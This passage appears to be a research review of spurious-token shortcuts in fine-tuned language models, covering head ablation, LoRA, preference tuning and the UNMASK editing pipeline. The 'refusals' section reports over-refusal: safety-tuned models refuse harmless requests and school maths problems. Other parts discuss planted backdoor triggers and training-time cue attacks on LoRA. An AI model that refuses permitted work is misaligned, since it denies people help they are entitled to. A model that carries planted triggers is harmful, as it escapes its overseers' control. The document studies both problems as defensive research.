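Results from other models are mixed. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling the attention pattern of single heads in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reduced the success of planted trigger phrases by 38% to 60%. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found no such effect in two chest X-ray classifiers, where switching off a suspected head changed predictions about as much for normal images as for images with a spurious feature. According to the paper, image models can spread information over several heads, so removing one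 head is a poor test.

A finer method removes parts of the computation smaller than an attention head. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses an extra network to split a model's internal vectors into features that people can often interpret. The test case was a classifier that had learned to use gender when predicting professions from biographies. People inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which almost eliminated the dependence on gender. Even without retraining, this worked as well as removing the 55 features most responsible for the gender signal, which the researchers could identify only with data in which gender and profession were unrelated. The people inspecting the features did not need such data, but they had to recognise which features represented gender.

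### A shortcut spread over many heads

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that a few attention heads carry a shortcut. Its model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and 28 layers and, like BERT, uses the context on both sides of each word. Laya answers a question about a text by choosing among options, each with a short name and a description. It computes each option's score from information collected at a marker in front of that option.

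The researchers moved each name to another option's description to test which of the two the model relied on. In a question about a customer's message, for example, the name "billing" might be paired with the description of the technical department. The description is supposed to define the option, so a model that still chooses by name is using a shortcut. Their fine-tuned model picked the option with the originally correct name in 58.8% of 951 questions and the one with the correct description in 33.1%.

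Khan and colleagues then replaced the output of whole heads with its average, starting with the heads that most favoured the name. In a separate intervention, they blocked only the attention from each marker to its own option's name. The middle column of the table covers two groups of questions they had not used to select the components.

| Intervention | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with original names |
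|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 heads off | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 40 heads off | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 heads off | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Attention to names blocked, layers 14 to 17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

No single attention head changed the rate of following names by more than 8.8 points. Switching off ten heads had little effect on the shortcut, and switching off 80 weakened it considerably but also ruined the model. Blocking one kind of connection in four layers removed most of the shortcut with almost no damage to the model, because the heads in those layers could still perform their other functions.

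This remedy requires knowing which tokens are the names. Laya's input format marks them, but in a film review someone would first have to identify the spurious word, and could then just delete it. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a remedy. The researchers confirmed the location by patching. Copying the markers' vectors from a run with the original names restored most of the correct prediction from layer 16 onwards, but almost none of it before layer 13.

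Attention scores were a poor guide to which heads were responsible. One head put 75% of its attention on the name, but across all 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of switching it off was 0.01. Unlike attention scores, path patching and HTA take account of a head's output.

Two differences could explain why the shortcut was concentrated in GPT-2 and spread out in Laya. GPT-2's most important label head is in the last layer and affects the prediction almost directly, while Laya has about ten more layers after it reads the names. GPT-2 also learned the actors' names as shortcuts during fine-tuning, from 72 reviews. Laya's preference for names mostly existed before fine-tuning by Khan and colleagues, when the model already followed them in 52.7% of questions. A preference learned over much more training may well involve more heads, but neither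 study tested this.

Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Laya on extra examples in which some names were replaced or moved to the wrong descriptions. It followed misplaced names in only 10.9% of questions. But when they blocked attention to the descriptions, two models trained this way followed the names in 56% to 58% of cases. The training had taught the models to give descriptions more weight but left the route from the names in place. A shortcut can therefore seem to be gone when other evidence outweighs it, and it may return when that evidence is weak.

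### Similar routes in larger language models

Two studies from 2026 found related mechanisms in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined invented stems with real drug-name endings, as in "dimicillin", and found that language models often treat the result as a real antibiotic. They then examined the internal activations of OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters, on 168 cases covering 56 endings. They patched activations from a prompt with a real ending into one where both the stem and the ending were invented.

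In both models, patching had strong effects at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the final position of the prompt, in later layers. Patching in a real stem had a much weaker effect than patching in a real ending. The same two stages appeared in GPT-2, where early layers added information to the representation of the actor's name and late heads carried label information to the final position.

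This parallel concerns only the route, because Mo and colleagues patched whole positions rather than individual heads. Unlike an actor's name, a drug's ending is partly legitimate evidence. Naming authorities assign endings to show a drug's class, so "-cillin" is a good reason to expect an antibiotic, but not to believe that a particular drug exists or shares another drug's properties. The models' explanations did little to reveal their reliance on endings. Given 70 invented names with real endings, Qwen2.5 chose the definition that the ending implied 41 times but mentioned the ending in only eight of those answers.

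In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found harmful attention in the later layers. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores for a right and a wrong answer. The models' accuracy was above 91% on prompts without a negation but only 45% to 58% on negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. The word "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often too little to change the answer.

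The researchers then restricted the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards to attend only to the current token and the first one. This effectively switches off attention in those layers while leaving the MLPs in place.

| Model | Negated prompts, full model | Late attention switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 45.2% | 65.9% |
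| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

All six models improved, and the best starting point was always in the second half of the network. Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer using the same prompts on which they report the gains, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts. The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. In Llama 3.1, switching off attention around layer 17 improved the answers, but switching it off around layer 14 made them much worse, because the attention heads there process the negation. As in Laya, useful and harmful computations lie close together.

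None of these models had been fine-tuned for the task. Their wrong answers reflect associations from pretraining, such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog". During OLMo 2's pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts first fell and later partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut formed early. Fine-tuning can also create new shortcuts. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, found no sign in pretrained BERT of the sentence-structure shortcuts that it uses for NLI after fine-tuning. Layers closer to the output contributed more to these shortcuts. The fine-tuned model relied on them but still retained information relevant to the task.

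## How strongly a single token can steer larger fine-tuned models

Most of the fine-tuned classifiers discussed so far have fewer than a billion parameters. Adjusting every weight of a larger model takes a lot of memory and computing time, so engineers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed, trains two narrow matrices B and A, and adds their product to the original:

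W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is called the rank. With d = 4,096, W₀ has 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 8,192 at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64.

### One added date per text

*LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied how models fine-tuned with LoRA respond to a cue added only to training texts of one class. The cue was a date, a country name or an HTML tag. The main experiments used six models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The four datasets were IMDB film reviews (two labels), short financial texts (three), commonsense questions (five) and biographies (28 professions).

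In one experiment, every training text of one class contained a date. The researchers then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

| Training data | Test texts assigned to class 0 | Assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The paper labels the first row "base model", but Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis on the same experiments, explains that this model was fine-tuned as usual, without the cue. IMDB is the only one of the four datasets with two labels, and half of its test reviews are positive, so the model in the second row classified at most 51.3% of them correctly.

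This cue is only loosely "a single token". Most texts received a different date, so the model learned that any date signals the class, and many models split a date into several tokens. In training, a date occurred in every text of one class and in none of the other. Bastings and colleagues had already shown that BERT learns such a rule. The new result extends this to LoRA, but it doesn't show how a model would respond to a natural cue that is rarer or less reliable, like the actors' names that GPT-2 learned from 0.3% of its training reviews.

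### More trainable capacity

The researchers then added the cue to only half of the training texts in one class and varied the rank. They measured the accuracy on test texts with the cue minus the accuracy on the same texts without it, which they call "accuracy degradation". Despite the name, a large value means that the cue helped the model, because the cue appears with its usual class in these tests. The table shows this difference in percentage points for a 335-million-parameter model on IMDB. "Heavy" means that the added items amounted to 10% of a text's length.

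| Rank | One date | One country | One HTML tag | Heavy dates | Heavy countries | Heavy tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 11.54 | 8.25 | 9.91 |
| 16 | 4.07 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 4.72 |
| 32 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.54 |
| 64 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.26 |

A higher rank increased the gap when the cue was a single country name or tag, but reduced it when the cues were heavy. Mateos Salles and colleagues present this reversal as a general pattern, but there are many exceptions. A single date shows the opposite trend in this model, though it fits the pattern in the 22-million-parameter one. For heavy cues, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), which compared ranks from 4 to 512, provides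 some independent support for the result with slight cues. It found that higher ranks made models more susceptible to trigger-like cues, while low ranks made them more susceptible to general corruption of the training data.

The gap is also a poor measure of reliance. The researchers use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of the classes. If there are C classes and a share q of the texts in one class receives the cue, then

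gap = (q/C) · (accuracy on those texts with the cue − accuracy on them without it).

With q = 0.5, the gap can't exceed 25 points on IMDB, 10 on the commonsense questions or 1.8 on the biographies. Several models had a gap of 10.04 points on the commonsense questions, which is the maximum, allowing for sampling variation. Those models must have gone from almost always wrong to almost always right on the texts that received a cue.

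A model can have a small gap even if it follows the cue. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a gap of only 0.95 points on IMDB at rank 1, which corresponds to 3.8 points on the affected reviews. If it already classified 96% of those reviews correctly without the cue, it could have followed the cue every time and gained only 4 points. Adding the cue to texts of the other class, as in the test with 25,000 reviews, would show whether the model follows it.

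### Are leaner set-ups more vulnerable?

In their abstract, Mateos Salles and colleagues write that more efficient LoRA set-ups make the model more vulnerable to "aggressive attacks". With slight cues, they mostly found the opposite. Full fine-tuning, the least efficient option, also did worse than LoRA on both models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the gap on IMDB, and its LoRA columns use heavy cues.

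| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 22 million parameters | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic, 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't specify how strong the cue was in the fully fine-tuned models. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that LoRA itself causes the problem. In the thesis, Mateos Salles drops the claim about resource-efficient set-ups and says that the effect of rank depends on how strong the cue is.

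Larger size does not reliably protect a model either. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points on IMDB with heavy dates, far larger than the gap for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. By the formula above, dates raised Mistral's accuracy on the affected reviews by about 49 points.

Mateos Salles explains the effect of rank geometrically. Adding the cue shifts a text's vector in one fixed direction, which even a rank-1 update can exploit, while the meaning of a review is spread over many directions and needs a higher rank. In this theory, a slight cue is enough to keep the loss low, so extra capacity only strengthens the model's reliance on it. A heavy cue no longer explains all the training data, so extra capacity goes into learning the task. But the cue occurred in half of one class's texts in both conditions, so the heavy cue left the same texts unexplained as the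 slight one. Mateos Salles describes the theory as a set of consistent assumptions, not a formal proof.

Incomplete training is a simpler explanation for much of the heavy-cue result. The smaller models trained for only 500 steps. With longer training, the smallest model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20.14 points to 6.95 after 5,000 steps and 5.27 after 30,000. At rank 64 it fell from 6.97 to 4.34, so most of the difference between the ranks disappeared. A rank-1 update may learn the obvious cue well before it learns the task.

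### Low entropy as a warning sign

Mateos Salles and colleagues also propose a definition of spurious tokens, based on the entropy of the label given that a token t is present:

H(y | t) = −Σ p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t)

The sum runs over the labels. With two labels, the entropy is 0 bits if the token always occurs with the same label and 1 bit if it occurs equally often with both. By this definition, a set of tokens is spurious if each has a much lower entropy than any token outside the set.

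Like other measures based only on label counts, this one flags genuine words: "excellent" and "performances" both have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The researchers say they are interested only in cues irrelevant to the meaning, but the formula doesn't test for relevance. Unlike PMI, it also ignores how common each label is overall. If 95% of comments are acceptable, a word that reveals nothing about the label has an entropy of only 0.29 bits.

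As with raw PMI, a word that occurs only once gets the most extreme score, which for entropy is zero. When the researchers plotted token entropies for their original datasets, they left out tokens found in fewer than 50 texts. Counting whole dates with the same cut-off would miss most of the cues they planted, because few individual dates appear in that many texts. Counting parts of dates, or grouping all dates together, would work better.

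Second, they propose measuring how evenly a model spreads its attention over a text. If the attention scores are a₁, a₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ, which is low when a few tokens get most of the attention. They suggest investigating a dataset if one class's attention entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's.

The published evidence for this rule is four pairs of values, all from the same two reviews and one attention head of the smallest model. The positive review, with dates, had between 87% and 94% of the entropy of the negative one, without dates. But the negative review is about 60% longer, with roughly 300 words and punctuation marks compared with 190 in the single-date version of the positive one. Perfectly even attention would have an entropy of 8.2 bits for the longer text and 7.6 for the shorter, a ratio of 92%. The rule would therefore flag a shortcut even if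 there were none. A fair test would compare the same review with and without the date, in models trained with and without the cue.

Cleaning the training data only partly protects a model from planted cues. When Mateos Salles and colleagues had language models paraphrase the training texts, the cues' success rate fell from 50.1% to 18.8%. Grammar-correction programs helped little.

### Refusals set off by harmless wording

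Safety tuning can create similar cues without anyone planting them. Developers fine-tune models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and those requests also contain harmless wording such as "Can you help me". A model that learns to associate this wording with refusing may turn down ordinary requests that contain it.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. They had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They also made looser paraphrases that dropped some details. The table gives the share of these harmless requests that the model refused.

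| Requests | Before tuning | Tuned on refusals only | Ordinary instructions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrites | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loosest paraphrases | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence, because a model that sees only refusals in training may learn to refuse everything. The last column is more informative, because the model refused less often when the wording was further from the training requests. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because in another test a model tuned with ordinary instructions mixed in refused 95.8% of school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests.

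Replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless rewrites, each with a helpful answer, reduced refusals of the maths problems to 1.0%. It worked less well on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, where refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. On one test, the model also complied with 8.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% without the replacement. The cues in this study are whole phrases and events, so a search for single words would find only part of them.

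Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, studied models that answer questions about images and were fine-tuned on a safety dataset called VLGuard. In that dataset, only unsafe questions began with "Share", while more than 80% of the safe ones began with "What". Changing the first word of a harmless question from "What" to "Share" could make the fine-tuned model refuse it. "Share" doesn't indicate whether a question is harmful, so it is a spurious token in the same sense as "Spielberg".

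In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) report the broadest measurements, from eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word in the same way changed refusals by at most 2 points, so rewording alone does not explain the drop. Language models, not people, checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning.

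The researchers also developed a score for finding such words. They recorded a model's internal vector just before its answer began, for prompts ending in a harm-related word such as "bomb" and for the same prompts ending in a neutral word such as "garden". The average difference between the two vectors, over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, gave a direction associated with refusal. They then scored 71,583 words by how far each one moved Qwen3.5-4B's vector in that direction.

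Unlike Chew and colleagues, they checked whether the score predicted behaviour. For each model, they added 40 words to new prompts, and the rank correlation between a word's score and the change in refusals ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding ten words that scored highest on harmless prompts raised refusals by 37 points compared with neutral words. The highest-scoring words were mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. A person might also read a question differently if it ended in a slur, so the synonym test is better evidence of a shortcut.

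Attention would have been a poor way to find these words, because Qwen3.5-4B attended no more to a harm-related word than to its neutral counterpart. MLPs in the later layers produced 73% of the shift in the internal vector, and direct attention to the word produced only 1%. In GPT-2, by contrast, attention heads in the late layers carried the effect of actors' names. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not compare models before and after safety tuning, so their experiments don't show whether it created the sensitivity.

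### Cues in preference tuning

Developers also tune models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β θ̃ · Δφ).

Here Δφ lists the differences in features between the preferred answer and the other one, θ̃ is the change in the model's weights, β is a constant, and σ converts a score into a probability. Any feature that predicts the preferred answer can reduce the loss, even a spurious one. Suppose that in each of ten pairs, only one answer contains "certainly", and that people preferred that answer in nine of them. The model can lower its loss by favouring the word, just as a classifier can by using "performances". Pairs in which both answers contain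 the word equally often don't have this effect, because the difference is zero.

It is unclear whether preference tuning is more or less prone to shortcuts than ordinary fine-tuning. Shuieh and colleagues compared DPO and a related preference method with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, but ordinary fine-tuning was more robust in complex tasks that depended on a long context.

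### Where fine-tuning stores a shortcut

If shortcuts occupied a separate part of the fine-tuning update, engineers could remove them without knowing which words were involved. Sun and Troitskii rely on this idea when they trim the update's smaller components. Controls support their view that the order of the components matters. On comments mentioning identity groups, keeping the smallest components destroyed accuracy faster than it reduced the shortcut, and keeping a random selection gave results in between.

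However, Sun and Troitskii needed 73% to 78% of the components to account for 90% of the update's total size (its summed squares), and the components don't fall into two visible groups. The distribution of sizes looked almost the same for natural shortcuts as for the artificial marker, where trimming could not separate the shortcut from the task, so nobody could tell from the sizes alone whether trimming would work. Their abstract mentions an up to fivefold reduction in the accuracy gap, but the largest reduction they report with little loss of accuracy is 68%, or about threefold.

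LoRA updates did not have the same structure. Sun and Troitskii suggest that full fine-tuning can put the task and weaker patterns in different components, while LoRA must fit both into a few. That would explain why a low rank reduced reliance on the shortcut only when it also lowered accuracy. Researchers should therefore compare ranks at equal task accuracy, which Mateos Salles and colleagues did not do.

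Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the shortcut in the largest component of a LoRA update. They reason that if every training example has the same unwanted trait, the examples' pushes on the weights add up in one direction, whereas a varied task pushes in many directions, so no single component contains much of it. They prove that the largest component approximates the trait if the trait is consistent, the task is varied, and the trait's push is much stronger than the task's.

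Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once, finds the largest component uvᵀ of each update and discards the rest. It then fine-tunes again from the start, removing from every gradient g the part that points in that direction:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever information about the trait it gained from pretraining, but fine-tuning can add little to that information. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested this on three tasks.

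| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary LoRA | With GRASP | Task score, ordinary LoRA | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% right-leaning answers | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 |

In the first two tasks, the unwanted effect was harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the third, it was a political slant on topics other than finance. The original model gave right-leaning answers on those topics 33.6% of the time. These traits affect whole answers, not just single words.

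The two studies may be compatible. The traits that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed were present in all or most of the training data, while the natural correlations in Sun and Troitskii's datasets were weaker and less consistent. The largest components may therefore capture a date that appears in every text of one class, while the smaller ones may capture a name like "Spielberg" that appears in few reviews. Neither team tested this with words of different frequencies. The methods also don't produce a list of words, so an engineer who wants to correct the training data still has to find the responsible tokens.

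## Removing the word to see whether the prediction moves

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK pipeline searches a dataset for spurious patterns, edits each pattern out of real texts and measures how far the model's predictions move. Most methods for finding spurious words produce a list without running this test.

In 2020, Wang and Culotta considered such experiments infeasible for many words and sentences, so they compared existing sentences instead. Language models have since made rewriting sentences cheap. A full run of UNMASK's discovery and editing stages on MNLI cost less than $10 in model fees.

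### From a suggestion to a tested pattern

GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training texts in batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text. One pattern for SST-2 is

`any(w in text.split() for w in ['worst', 'cheap', 'lazy'])`

which is true if a sentence contains at least one of the three words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches GPT-4o's description, and the pipeline discards near-duplicates.

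The next stage looks for links between patterns and labels with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a link at least as strong as the observed one if the two were unrelated. On MNLI, 172 patterns and three labels made 516 tests, so some links would look significant by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first i of them, where i is the largest number for which

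p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) · 0.05.

This limits the expected share of chance findings among the accepted links to 5%. It is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction that Gardner and colleagues used. The largest p-value to pass was about 0.004, whereas a Bonferroni correction at the same 5% would have required a value below 0.0001. Each link also has to pass again on the 30% of texts held back for replication. To choose which ten patterns to keep, UNMASK scores the surviving ones by the strength of the link, how many texts with the label contain the pattern, and how well the pattern predicts the label.

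| Patterns remaining | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
| After removing near-duplicate descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| With working code | 301 | 418 |
| After removing patterns that cover the same texts | 172 | 223 |
| Statistically confirmed and selected | 10 | 10 |

The ten selected patterns include known biases of MNLI, such as negation and word overlap. This is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because GPT-4o's training data probably included papers describing these biases. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed nine of the same ten patterns, but its training data may have included the same papers.

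UNMASK is also poorly suited to finding rare single words. A name that occurs in one text in a thousand would appear about five times in the sample and once or twice in the part held back for replication. Such a name could not pass the second test even if every text containing it had the same label.

### Editing the pattern out

Before editing anything, UNMASK applies the screening test described earlier, which checks whether the model predicts a cue's label too often on texts where that label is wrong. The test eliminated none of the ten MNLI patterns for either BERT or RoBERTa.

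GPT-4o then rewrites texts that contain a pattern, changing as little as possible. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the shift is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the probability after the edit from itself, which is evidently a misprint.) If the probability of contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the shift is −15 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used by the model if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level.

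By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa six. The table shows seven of them.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Texts edited | Shift in BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
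| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

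None of the ten patterns is a single word. The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but in its results that figure is for a list of 21 negation words.

The last row has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is sound, but this row is a poor example. The pattern shifted BERT's predictions more than two patterns that passed the test did. It failed because only 27 texts were available, which gave the test a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, even at the less strict 5% level. An 80% chance at the 1% level would have required about 120 texts. The three patterns that only BERT used are better evidence, because the same edits moved RoBERTa's predictions by less than three points.

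### What else an edit changes

In one of the paper's examples, the premise is about temples in Nepal and the hypothesis is that no temples there may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o deleted "all" twice from the premise and changed the hypothesis to say that temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The rewrite removed four of the ten patterns.

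If the model's prediction had changed, the edit could not have shown which of the four caused the change. UNMASK removes all the patterns it finds in a text at once and attributes the whole shift in the prediction to each one, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe the shift as an upper bound on what a single pattern contributes.

The new hypothesis is still negative because it contains "cannot", which was not on the list of 21 negation words, although "can't" was. A model that treats any negation as a sign of contradiction could predict the same label for both versions, and the test would miss its reliance on negation.

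Edits that change the correct label can exaggerate a model's reliance on a cue. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. Suppose a model always gives the correct label a probability of 1. If 10% of the edits changed the correct label, the average probability of the old label would fall by 10 points, even though the model relied on no cue. Four of the nine patterns confirmed on BERT had shifts smaller than 10 points.

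This is a worst case, because the five doubtful MNLI edits were mild, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer could have accepted them all. Changed labels also can't easily explain the patterns that only BERT used, since they should have moved RoBERTa's predictions too. But they could explain part of the effect of the patterns that both models appeared to use.

An edit may also make the text harder. To remove word overlap from an entailed pair, GPT-4o has to express the same idea in different words, and Joshi and colleagues found that low-overlap entailments can require knowledge that high-overlap ones do not. Comparing each edit with one that changes about as many words and keeps the pattern would help separate these effects, but Ravuru and Srivastava report no such comparison.

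Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with IMDB reviews and a reward model, which scores the quality of a text. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, and the other reviews so that they did. The first letter should not affect the score. But GPT-4o also corrected the errors, so comparing originals with rewrites made it look as if an initial vowel lowered the score.

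Their remedy is to rewrite twice. If y is a text with the feature, Re(y, 0) is a version without it and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is that version with the feature put back. The effect of the feature on the score R is then the average of

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

GPT-4o has corrected the errors in both versions, so the corrections cancel out. In the experiment, this estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers had added. Reber and colleagues proved that the method works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature. UNMASK compares edited texts with the originals, so it does not cancel out unwanted changes in this way.

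### Toxic comments

On CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the edits had much larger effects. All ten selected patterns passed on both models, with shifts of between −24 and −67 points on BERT. Six of the patterns contained identity words such as "black" or "Muslim", which GPT-4o found without access to any identity labels. In a stricter version of the test, which removed one pattern and kept the others, nine still passed on BERT.

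Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to correct the model. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the classification head, on equal numbers of texts with and without each pattern for each label. Product of experts (PoE) trains the main model alongside a simple one that is given only the patterns, so that the main model learns what the simple one cannot predict from them. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

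| Source of the patterns | DFR | PoE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.97% | 58.97% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% | 69.34% |
| PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.19% | Not given |
| GPT-4o's suggestions without the tests | 65.10% | Not given |
| UNMASK, all ten patterns | 70.67% | 66.03% |
| UNMASK, the nine that passed singly | 71.84% | 65.96% |

With DFR, the nine patterns raised worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points. An earlier study reached 70.1% with identity labels supplied by people, so UNMASK can apparently replace that labelling.

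The evidence that the edits improved the list is much weaker. Dropping the one pattern that failed the stricter test added 1.17 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (1.94 points with nine patterns and 2.79 with ten). The fairest comparison with the filtered PMI words uses all ten patterns, because neither list had been filtered by single-pattern edits at that stage. UNMASK scores 2.5 points higher in that comparison, which is also less than the standard deviation between its runs.

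The PMI words did better with PoE, although all ten were insults and none named an identity. For every identity, PoE was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones when it used UNMASK's patterns instead of the simpler lists. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods were within 0.6 points of one another. Accuracy on the worst group therefore depends on how a method trades one kind of error for the other, and a good score does not prove that the words the method used were spurious.

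Reducing a model's reliance on a pattern also doesn't guarantee better predictions. On MNLI, DFR reduced the shifts the edits caused by 62%, but BERT's accuracy on the worst group, neutral pairs containing a negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. PoE that also weighted the examples worked better, raising BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

### Why no sentiment word appeared to matter

Sentiment classification produced the opposite result. UNMASK selected ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". The average odds ratio was about 5 on both datasets. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred in enough texts to test, and BERT used none of them. The average shift was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

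Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this. They argue that sentiment words carry the meaning of the label itself, so their correlation with it is not spurious and the test was right to reject them. This explains why the words are legitimate evidence, but not why removing them left the predictions unchanged. A model that reads reviews properly should rely on words like "excellent". In the appendix, they suggest that the models have learned to ignore these words, which would be strange for a classifier with 92% accuracy on IMDB.

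A likelier explanation is that the edits kept the sentiment. Suppose a model calls the invented sentence "A terrific film" positive with a probability of 0.97. Deleting "terrific" might reduce this to 0.55, but "A film" is no longer a positive review, so the edit would fail the label check. An acceptable edit must express the praise another way, such as "A film that I enjoyed from start to finish". If the model still gives a probability of 0.97, the shift is zero, even though the model relied entirely on the praise in both versions.

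The instructions to GPT-4o forbid replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym, but they also require the label to stay the same, so even a short sentence must still convey its sentiment some other way. The shifts were smaller on SST-2, where sentences average only 19 tokens, than on IMDB, where reviews average 231. We would expect the opposite if the null result arose mainly because other words support the label when one is removed, since short sentences have fewer such words.

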